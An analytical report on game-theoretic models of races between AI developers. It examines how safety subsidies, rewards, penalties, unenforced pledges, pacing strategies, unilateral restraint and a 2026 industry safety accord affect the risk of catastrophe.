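A subsidy lowers the cost of safety or lets a developer afford more of it, whereas sharing the prize or the technology changes what a developer gains by winning. A government or charity could give developers money or computing power to use as they like, or pay only for safety work. It could also fund public research that makes every developer's safety work more productive. But a developer that has become safer can then go faster without taking more risk than before.

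This difficulty does not arise in the 2013 model. With two developers, µ and enmity at 1, and nobody knowing anyone's capability, each developer gives up 0.5 units of speed and gets a safety level of 0.5. Suppose public research doubles the safety gained per unit of speed given up. Winning is then worth twice as much, which doubles the gain from hurrying, but each unit of speed a developer regains also adds twice as much risk. These changes cancel, so each developer still gives up 0.5 units of speed. This now gives complete safety, and the probability of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero.

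### How faster racing uses up safety gains

The cancellation depends on the simple form of the 2013 model. In Gan's model, developers use part of the safety gain to move faster. Each laboratory speeds up until one more month of delay would remove just enough hazard to meet its hurdle, the minimum reduction that makes waiting worthwhile. More safety research leaves less hazard for that month to remove, so waiting is no longer worthwhile at the old speed and the laboratory accelerates.

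In his model, Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Safety knowledge then grows only 1.6 times as fast, because he assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. The laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. By Gan's formulas, it would have fallen to 46 percent if the laboratories had kept capability research at 50 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research speed, the probability is 4.1 percent.

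Public research that makes safety work more productive has a similar effect.

| Productivity of safety research | Computing power racing laboratories spend on capability research | Risk if they stayed at 50% | Risk after they respond | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of baseline | 95% | 86% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 61% | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
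| 1.5 times baseline | 78% | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice baseline | 95% | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

When safety research improves on the baseline, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Most of the gain remains, so the offset is a poor reason not to fund safety research. But even doubling the research's productivity leaves accident risk at 44 percent, while a common rule lowers it to below 6 percent without any improvement in productivity.

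The first row shows that better safety research can also slow a race. When safety research is unproductive, the laboratories never learn enough from a month of waiting to meet their hurdle, so they race as fast as they can. Raising productivity from three quarters of the baseline to the baseline makes waiting worthwhile. The risk then falls by 14 percentage points, compared with 11 if the laboratories had kept racing at full speed.

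Gan probably overstates how much real laboratories would speed up. In his model, income from customers does not enter a laboratory's payoff, so a laboratory can take all of its customers' computing power without lowering its payoff. A real company needs that income to pay for its chips. Gan also imposes the safety share instead of letting laboratories choose it. If they could choose it under the same payoff, they would move computing power from customers to safety without a subsidy, so the model can't be used to estimate how large a subsidy would have to be.

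Economists call this kind of offset risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of Peltzman (1975), who found that drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. In principle, riskier behaviour can offset a safety improvement partly, fully or more than fully.

A full reversal, in which safety research raises the risk of an accident, is most plausible when developers have been avoiding a technology because of its dangers. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that making the riskiest ones safer may help less than expected or even backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 1 if a technology works and loses 4 if it causes an accident. At a 25 percent risk of an accident, the state expects to lose 0.25 and does not deploy it. If research cuts the risk to 15 percent, the state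 expects to gain 0.25 and deploys it. The probability of an accident has then risen from zero to 15 percent, and an accident may also harm the state's rivals.

Sharing safety research with everyone does not remove this problem. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive model from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, starts with a breakthrough that every company and government knows about and that makes many AI systems safer with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes from the model that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

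### Paying only for safety work

Even when support is tied to safety work, a developer can use it to free its own resources for speed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and other uses. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power and uses 5 for safety and 50 for capability research. If a funder adds 5 units for safety work only, the laboratory can use those for safety and move its own 5 to capability research. It would then meet the funder's terms while doing no more safety work than before and 10 percent more capability research.

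A funder could pay only for safety work beyond what the developer already does, but a developer that expected this would have a reason to do less beforehand. The funder could instead require that a minimum share of the developer's computing power go to safety, but when Gan tested this policy, the laboratories raced faster. To prevent that, the funder would also have to limit capability research. The subsidy would then amount to a common rule with a payment attached. Developers might accept it more readily than a rule without payment, but it would work only if every serious competitor took the money.

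Safety work is also hard to define. Gan notes that safety research is difficult to distinguish from capability research, and that genuine safety research can advance capabilities. For example, a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so subsidizing that work would directly speed up the race.

The wording of a safety pledge matters because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on the safety of superintelligent AI, over four years. If its total computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the laboratories in his model, the entire pledged amount would equal 1.25 percent of the total after two years. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan also cites, proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development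 budgets go to safety and ethical use, a commitment that would grow with the budget.

Gan's companion paper compares two sources of computing power for extra safety research, customer service and capability research. It models a single laboratory under a regulator, so there is no race. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the laboratory devotes the most computing power to safety early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

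In Gan's model, the laboratory no longer needs computing power for capability research after the takeoff period. If it can then give customers more than 63.5 percent of its computing power, they lose more from a delay in reaching that point than from giving up some service now, so the computing power for safety should come from their share. If it can give them less, some should come from capability research too.

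Early spending is more effective because safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, and because customers lose less while the models are still weak. Gan does not consider a taxpayer subsidy, but the first reason would also apply to a subsidy. Raising the safety share by the same amount would also cost less early in the takeoff period, when laboratories have fewer chips.

### Money and computing power without conditions

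A grant that developers can spend as they like affects safety indirectly, by changing who is ahead or what they can afford. In the earlier example with public capabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2. A grant that raises the leader's capability by 0.1 doubles its margin over the runner-up and its safety. The same grant to the runner-up erases that margin and reduces safety to zero. Giving it to all three leaves safety at 0.2.

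Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that must buy their computing power. Each divides its purchase between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance. If it spends X<sub>p</sub> on performance and X<sub>s</sub> on safety, its performance p and safety s are

p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

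s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>.

Here s is the odds against a disaster, so s = 4 means a 20 percent risk. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

If cheaper computing power leads a developer to double its purchases of both safety and performance, its safety odds are multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 0.5, a risk of 20 percent falls to 17 percent. With θ at 1.5, it rises to 23 percent, because the improvement in performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that when two identical developers choose their purchases strategically, cheaper computing power likewise makes the race safer only if θ is below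 α/β. Above that threshold, a higher price makes the race safer.

Nobody knows which side of the line advanced AI falls on. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, which suggests cheaper computing power might help. But the systems in that study were far weaker than today's, and being harmless in conversation is easier than being safe when acting alone.

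A large enough subsidy to one developer can reduce the risk almost to zero. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous. The near-zero result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If a better AI were worth more even without rivals, the recipient would still have a reason to put performance first. A subsidy this large would also in effect choose the winner, which raises the same worries about concentrated power as a joint project.

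If the funder can afford only a moderate subsidy, which developer to help, if either, depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halve the price that one or the other pays. When θ is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is safer because it relieves the pressure on the likelier winner. When θ is very high, helping neither is safest. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it can be better to help the weaker one, which would otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

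In this model, subsidizing the developer that cares more about safety reliably helps only if the other developer thinks safety is far easier than it really is and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two differ in how much they fear a disaster, subsidizing the less cautious one is often safer, because it relieves the pressure on that developer and the more cautious one won't sacrifice much safety in response. Subsidizing the more cautious developer pushes its rival to cut back on safety. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically on selected cases but did not prove them, so they are more useful as warnings than as a guide to choosing recipients.

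Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make AGI more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, which is why Dziuda proposes pairing a cap with support.

The simplified race from the section on joint projects shows how such a change can happen. Suppose a catastrophe is again three times as bad as winning is good, and every firm's budget grows tenfold. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 11.7 to 11.2 percent with two firms, but rises from 13.8 to 14.2 percent with three.

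Larger budgets bring the end of the race closer, so each firm gives more weight to what it expects from that end. In a race between two firms, each expects to gain on average, so a firm that gives up some speed for safety can still expect a good outcome and can be patient. With three firms, each expects to lose on average, and as the loss comes closer, each has more reason to gamble on winning first. The changes are small even with ten times the money, so in this example the number of firms matters more than their budgets. This race is much simpler than the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model, where the effect could be larger.

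### Rewarding safe conduct

A funder could also reward developers for what they have done instead of paying them in advance. Han and colleagues' race game helps show when this works. Two developers compete to complete W steps. At each step, a developer can play SAFE, which costs c and gives it a speed of 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and gives it a higher speed, s. The developers share a small benefit at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, the risk of a setback.

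In a short race, the prize matters far more than the costs and benefits along the way. The table gives each developer's average payoff per step, in units of B/W.

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s. But developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and against an even mix of rivals, safety earns more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). A reward could be useful between these two thresholds, which are 33 and 78 percent when s is 1.5, as mentioned in the first section.

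*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can reward one another, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. A reward speeds up the recipient and slows down the giver. If the recipient gains only as much speed as the giver loses, rewards don't help safe developers compete with unsafe ones. If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and reduces the giver's by 1.5, safe developers that give rewards can outcompete unsafe ones whenever the risk of a setback is above 44 percent.

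Even then, rewards are hard to sustain. A safe developer that accepts rewards but gives none does better than one that gives them, so givers become rare. Unsafe developers can then spread again until givers return. Han and colleagues find that rewards still help safe conduct spread, even though few developers give them.

A government is not in the race, so it could pay for rewards without falling behind. Han and colleagues did not model this, but a small change to their game can. Suppose the government gives safe developers enough computing power to raise their speed from 1 to 1.4, while unsafe developers still move at 1.5. The unsafe developer still wins every race against a safe one, and unsafe conduct prevails until the risk of a setback reaches 69 percent, compared with 78 percent without the reward. If the government raises safe developers' speed just above 1.5, they win every race against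 unsafe ones and the conflict disappears. Luck plays a larger part in a real race, so the change would be less abrupt, but a reward that makes up most of the speed lost to safety may still achieve much less than one that makes up all of it.

Rewards for safety are wasted when the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, because developers already act safely. Below 33 percent, the rewards that Han and colleagues studied don't change developers' conduct either. They find that encouraging some risk-taking can be better in long races when setbacks are unlikely. These judgments count only the developers' own gains and losses. If accidents also hurt the public, safety could be worth paying for at a much lower risk.

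A funder might not need to reward every developer. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the same game on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct was much less common than when every developer had the same number of rivals, and they suggest that intervening with a well-chosen minority could influence the rest. But their simulations had at least 100 developers, and a handful of leading laboratories that all compete with one another would be more like the case in which the network makes little difference.

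Penalties work in more cases than rewards. In the 2020 study by Han and colleagues, slowing down an unsafe rival can promote safety even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. But very effective penalties also deter unsafe conduct when the risk is below 33 percent, where the developers would all do better by being fast. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows the level of risk, and strong penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. Liability is another form of penalty, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential. Developers could also accept penalties voluntarily by making safety pledges that carry sanctions, as Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape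 from over-regulation in AI development*.

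## When would rivals keep a safety agreement that nobody enforces?

Subsidies, rewards and fines need an authority to hand them out, and rival developers may have no such authority above them, especially if they are states. They could still agree to go slowly. The agreement would last if each developer did better by keeping it than by breaking it, which depends on how much a developer gains by speeding up alone and how soon its rivals can respond.

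### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two rivals who both prefer a slow race to a fast one may be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by speeding up regardless of what the other does, whereas in a stag hunt, each gains by speeding up only if the other does too. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their places, while any of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

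In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a condition that separates the two games. Two countries each choose between ordinary development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to safety. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophes that a hurried AGI could cause.

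A country that accelerates alone therefore loses c and gains

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

from its better chance of being first. If G is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The table uses invented numbers, with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, so G is 2.

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
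|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| This country holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

At a cost of 1, a promise to hold back would not restrain the countries by itself, because each would get 7 instead of 6 by breaking it. A remedy has to change the payoffs. It could penalize accelerating by more than 1, or share the prize so that the difference between first and second place falls from 8 to below 4.

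At a cost of 3, neither country wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so the agreement needs no penalty. But a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too, because its payoff is then 3 if it cheats and 1 if it holds back. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above G/c, which is 67 percent here. If the cost were 20, the threshold would be 10 percent.

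Governments act on what they believe the benefits and risks to be. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and that they could cooperate if both came to think the risks outweigh the benefits. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore partly replace a penalty, provided that both governments accepted it and each knew that the other had.

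Restraint may also be easier than it looks in the model, where one hurried country is enough to cause the full harm, so holding back while a rival accelerates prevents none of it. Abraham and colleagues mention that two hurried countries might create more danger than one. If the second added more than 2 to the harm in this example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival didn't.

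Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligent AI is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if winning would bring a decisive military advantage, racing risks the war described in the section on joint projects, a loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so both states should prefer that neither builds it. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither builds and 1 if both try. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

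Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence that the rival will hold back. The United States is about to build superintelligent AI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It builds anyway, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers equally bad. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The threshold is higher in this example because winning is worth more, since the United States expects to win safely nine times out of ten. In the payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, winning alone is nearly as bad as losing, so a state that believed those payoffs would need little reassurance to hold back.

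### How soon a rival can respond

The countries in these examples choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, each can punish the other for cheating, as long as neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would accelerate in the last round, so neither would lose anything by accelerating in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the race. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues give each round a fixed probability that somebody builds AGI. The countries follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

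Suppose the two countries earn the same from their existing AI at either speed. A country that breaks the agreement then always incurs the cost c, but gets its advantage G only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Under Abraham and colleagues' formulas, the agreement holds if the probability of that is below c/G. With c = 1 and G = 2, the values that made a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose once, the limit is 50 percent. If the probability is 10 percent, cheating is worth 5.2 on average and keeping the agreement is worth 6.

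An unenforced safety agreement gets weaker as AGI gets closer, because the same delay in responding to a violation takes up more of the remaining race. It also gets weaker if faster development brings in more money before AGI arrives.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can respond to each other at any moment. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, meaning the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. The risk can grow with the gap, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they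 advance together.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm acts as follows.

- **Behind its rival:** it races until it catches up.
- **Level with its rival:** it races if both are below the safety level and advances at speed g if they are on it. If they are above it, it pauses until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting would cost more than it saved.
- **Ahead of its rival:** it chooses how far to go before it stops and lets the rival catch up. It may stop at once or never.

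A leader that follows this strategy and slows down gives up its lead. The strategy requires no punishment, and the firms need to know only each firm's current position and the current state of safety.

Whether the firms will follow the pacing strategy depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level as profitable as it is under the real, changing hazard. Fudenberg and Koh can construct the strategy only if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here, 1 − g is how much faster two firms advance when both race than when both pace, and α − β is how much each unit of shared progress raises profits. If the effective hazard is below this threshold, the firms earn more by racing together, so neither has a reason to wait for safety.

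Permanent racing also stops being an equilibrium above an upper limit, (1 − g)α. This limit is higher because a firm whose rival already races loses β whatever it does, so its own extra speed gains it the full α and only a larger hazard can make it slow down.

The next table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. They worked out the 0.9 case, and the other two rows follow from their formulas. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time.

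| Effective hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

An agreement would make a difference only in the middle row, at 0.9, where the firms are in a stag hunt and each races if it expects the other to race. At 0.3, neither firm wants an agreement, and at 1.2, permanent racing would break down even without one.

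In the middle case, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that tries slowing down. If its rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced all along. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the leader's payoff is about 7 percent higher by their formulas. Slowing down is therefore worth trying if the leader thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above roughly 17 percent. The leader risks little because its lead is small and it can start racing again.

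Whenever two firms tied at the safety level would both earn more by pacing, pacing is an equilibrium, so this model has no prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks away has its rival racing just behind it, so it faces the danger of a race without gaining a lasting lead. If the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, the harsher threat of a grim trigger makes permanent pacing possible under exactly the same condition as the pacing strategy.

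The result is encouraging, but it depends on the favourable assumptions that firms see each other's progress immediately and that no firm can win by reaching a finish line before its rival can respond. If firms can hide their progress, as the next section discusses, pacing is harder to sustain.

A profitable agreement would not always be safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing beyond the safety level and both earn more than they would by pacing. In the top row of the table, firms that care only about profit are right to race, but a race that continues forever at a positive hazard eventually ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh leave out the harm to everyone else. Firms that took it into account would find pacing easier.

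### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety research favours pacing, even though it makes racing less dangerous by keeping a racing firm from getting so far ahead of safety. It also makes racing less rewarding, because pacing firms advance almost as fast. Fudenberg and Koh show that the loss of reward matters at least as much as the fall in danger, so firms can pace over a wider range of hazards and race forever over a narrower one.

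Racing can still be an equilibrium. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, both the danger and the reward of racing shrink to zero as g approaches 1, and neither clearly outweighs the other. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to about 0.66 would remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard rose only half as steeply, racing would remain an equilibrium however close g came to 1.

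The result would be different if going even slightly beyond the safety level brought a constant hazard of 0.9. Racing would then stop being an equilibrium once g exceeded 0.55. Faster safety research can therefore end the race by itself if exceeding the safety level slightly is dangerous enough. If the danger builds up gradually, the firms may still need an agreement.

### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

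A developer that wants a slower race might start by slowing its own work. Gan compares slowing down alone with a rule shared by three laboratories, each of which spends half its computing power on capability research when racing.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Response of each rival | Risk if one laboratory slows down | Risk if all three adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
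| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row is the case from the section on joint projects, where one laboratory achieves 27 percent of what the rule would. The gain is small because the other two laboratories, either of which could cause an accident, are still racing. Most of it comes from the first laboratory's own actions. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be 61 percent, so their response lowers it by only about 4 points more.

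By Gan's formulas, the laboratory's restraint would also reduce its own expected payoff by about a fifth. Each rival's would roughly double, since the rivals would be safer and have one fewer serious competitor for the prize. Under the common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple.

Gan expects a joint pledge on speed to fail for the same reason. At the agreed pace, another month of delay is worthwhile for the group, but a laboratory deciding for itself would accept the delay only if it removed 33 times as much hazard. That figure assumes a 75 percent risk in the race. With a 25 percent risk, it falls to about 7 times, so the temptation to break the pledge is weaker but still strong.

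Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about such pledges mainly because their firms can change speed. Each of Gan's laboratories chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so rivals cannot respond when a laboratory breaks a pledge. Gan acknowledges that letting strategies change over time could alter his results. Which model suits a given race depends on whether rivals can see a broken pledge and respond before the race ends.

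Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find more value in one developer's restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down in response, which can leave every firm better off, including the one that committed.

In the simplified race from the section on joint projects, a firm can gain by committing to spend slightly less on speed. With two firms and a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good, each firm spends 11.7 percent of its budget on speed. If one firm could bind itself to 9 percent, the other would reduce its share to 10.9 percent. The first firm's expected payoff would rise by about 14 percent, and its rival's would nearly double. But if the first firm bound itself to a drastic cut, to 5 percent, it would lose about a third of its payoff.

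The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differs from Gan's mainly in what a developer does with the resources it takes away from speed. In their model, those resources go to safety, so when a rival slows down, its AI also becomes less dangerous. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power and gives the rest to customers, so a slower laboratory is safer only because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate.

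In Gan's model, rivals also have less reason to follow when one laboratory slows down. His baseline prize is exactly at the threshold between rivals speeding up and slowing down in response (see the section on joint projects), so a laboratory that pledges a very small slowdown gets no response from its rivals.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down when one laboratory shows great restraint, and he asks how much this achieves compared with a rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitments can help in some environments. Both models also assume that the developer cannot break its commitment. A real company would need a way to bind itself, since its rivals would have little reason to slow down for a promise that its board could later cancel.

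### Pledges with penalties attached

Developers could agree to be penalized for breaking their safety promises. In a model by Han and colleagues, developers choose between going their own way and joining a binding agreement to act safely. Either the other developers or an institution can sanction members that break the agreement. Han and colleagues find that such pledges lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they consider.

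The payoffs of their earlier race game, given in the previous section, help explain why. If unsafe developers again work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 67 percent. Both developers would do better if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe. Above 67 percent the game is a stag hunt, so a developer has no reason to break a pledge that its rival keeps, although unsafe conduct can still spread by imitation until the risk reaches 78 percent.

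Suppose the risk is 50 percent. In the units used earlier, two safe developers each get 0.5, and two unsafe ones each get 0.375. A developer that breaks its pledge while its rival stays safe expects 0.75. A penalty that takes away more than a third of that 0.75 makes breaking the pledge worse than keeping it. The necessary share is largest at the bottom of the range, where it is a half, so a penalty of slightly more than half the expected winnings would be enough whenever both developers gain from being safe.

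When the risk is below 33 percent, two developers would both do better by moving fast, so they would not sign. Han and colleagues present voluntary pledges as an alternative to over-regulation partly for this reason. A regulator that overestimated the danger could slow everyone down unnecessarily, while a pledge takes effect only if developers think it worth making. The weakness of a pledge is that developers that ignored harm to the public, or underestimated the risk, would fail to sign when they should.

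The penalty still has to work against a developer that may have just won the race. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, lists some sanctions that rivals could use before anyone wins. They could stop sharing knowledge with a developer that broke the agreement, or damage its reputation so that it struggled to hire and keep researchers. An institution could also shut it out of a common pool of AI knowledge and tools. In earlier models and laboratory experiments on cooperation, penalties worked only if they grew with the offence and harmed the recipient much more than the punisher. A leading developer that needs little from the others would be hard to punish in this way. Han and colleagues also warn that agreements on climate, fisheries and timber have been difficult to monitor and enforce because the parties are sovereign.

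### What the industry offered in 2026

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, other leaders of AI companies voiced support, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Fudenberg and Koh also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories urge the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

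If the company leaders mean what they say, they do not think they are in the top row of the racing and pacing table, where firms earn more by racing together. But rivals can infer little from words alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that intends to race still wants the others to slow down, so it has reason to praise restraint. The same is true in many stag hunts. In Abraham and colleagues' example with a cost of 3, a country that has decided to accelerate gets 5 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival also accelerates.

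A leader that visibly slowed down would give its rivals better evidence that it did not mean to race, because a developer that did would be reluctant to lose its lead. The slowdown would not have to last long. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with a small advantage risks little by slowing down until its rival catches up and then seeing what the rival does.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with the American president on 29 September 2026, takes a different approach. According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control:

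1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended,
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work,
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
4. a committee of independent board members to keep watch over the other three.

The companies also promised regular meetings to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention how fast anyone may develop AI.

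In Gan's model, audits don't change how much companies gain from getting ahead of one another. Audits may lead companies to do more or better safety work, which would lower the risk, but the companies would offset part of that reduction by going faster, as the previous section explained.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the effect of audits depends on what they improve. If they help institutions and safety research advance faster, they raise g and make pacing easier. If they only make it less dangerous to run ahead of safety, they could make pacing impossible. In the example, if audits lowered the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.4, racing would be more profitable than pacing for both firms, at 0.42 against 0.40. The firms would be better off, but they would have switched from a safe course to one that eventually ends in disaster.

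The regular meetings could become a place to discuss speed, within the limits of competition law. AI companies have since asked for an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that at least some of them want an agreement that includes their rivals. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense to turn their four steps into law over time. Gan points out that such a law would make the controls binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

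## What must rivals be able to see for an agreement to hold?

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can match each other's pace because each sees the other's progress immediately. In the 2013 model, though, seeing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, so the first model seems to support openness and the second secrecy.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because the models deal with different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is, because a developer can then judge whether cutting corners could decide the race. An agreement depends mainly on knowing whether a rival is complying with it.

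### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Even in the 2013 model, public knowledge of capabilities can lower the risk of disaster. When two developers with enmity at 0.5 each know their own capability, letting them also see each other's lowers the probability of disaster from 78 to 67 percent if µ is 0.5, but raises it from 19 to 23 percent if µ is 2. A developer that sees only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and two developers are rarely both weak when µ is large. But a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks however strong both are.

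Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging developers to share what they know when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They conceded in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

The 2013 model also assumes that the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the study of technology races mentioned in the section on sharing the prize, let luck play a part. In their model, a developer whose score is k higher than its rival's wins with probability

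1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. Developers have a strong reason to cut corners if they learn they are close in capability, but little reason if they learn they are far apart. As luck becomes more important, those that know they are far apart quickly become more careful. Developers that can't see each other's capabilities never find out that they are far apart, so they keep taking risks.

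The dividing line of 6 applies only to that pair of values. For those values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are public or private, so the line might be lower in a race where making capabilities public did more harm to begin with. It is unclear how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. Emery and colleagues suggest that small leads matter more if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less if developers are searching among many untested ideas. Recent progress has relied heavily on computing power, so the danger that Armstrong and colleagues described may be real.

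In both models, the race is at least as safe when developers know nothing, even about themselves, as when they know something. Such ignorance is hardly a practical goal, since real developers have some idea of their own progress.

### Reporting on the promise alone

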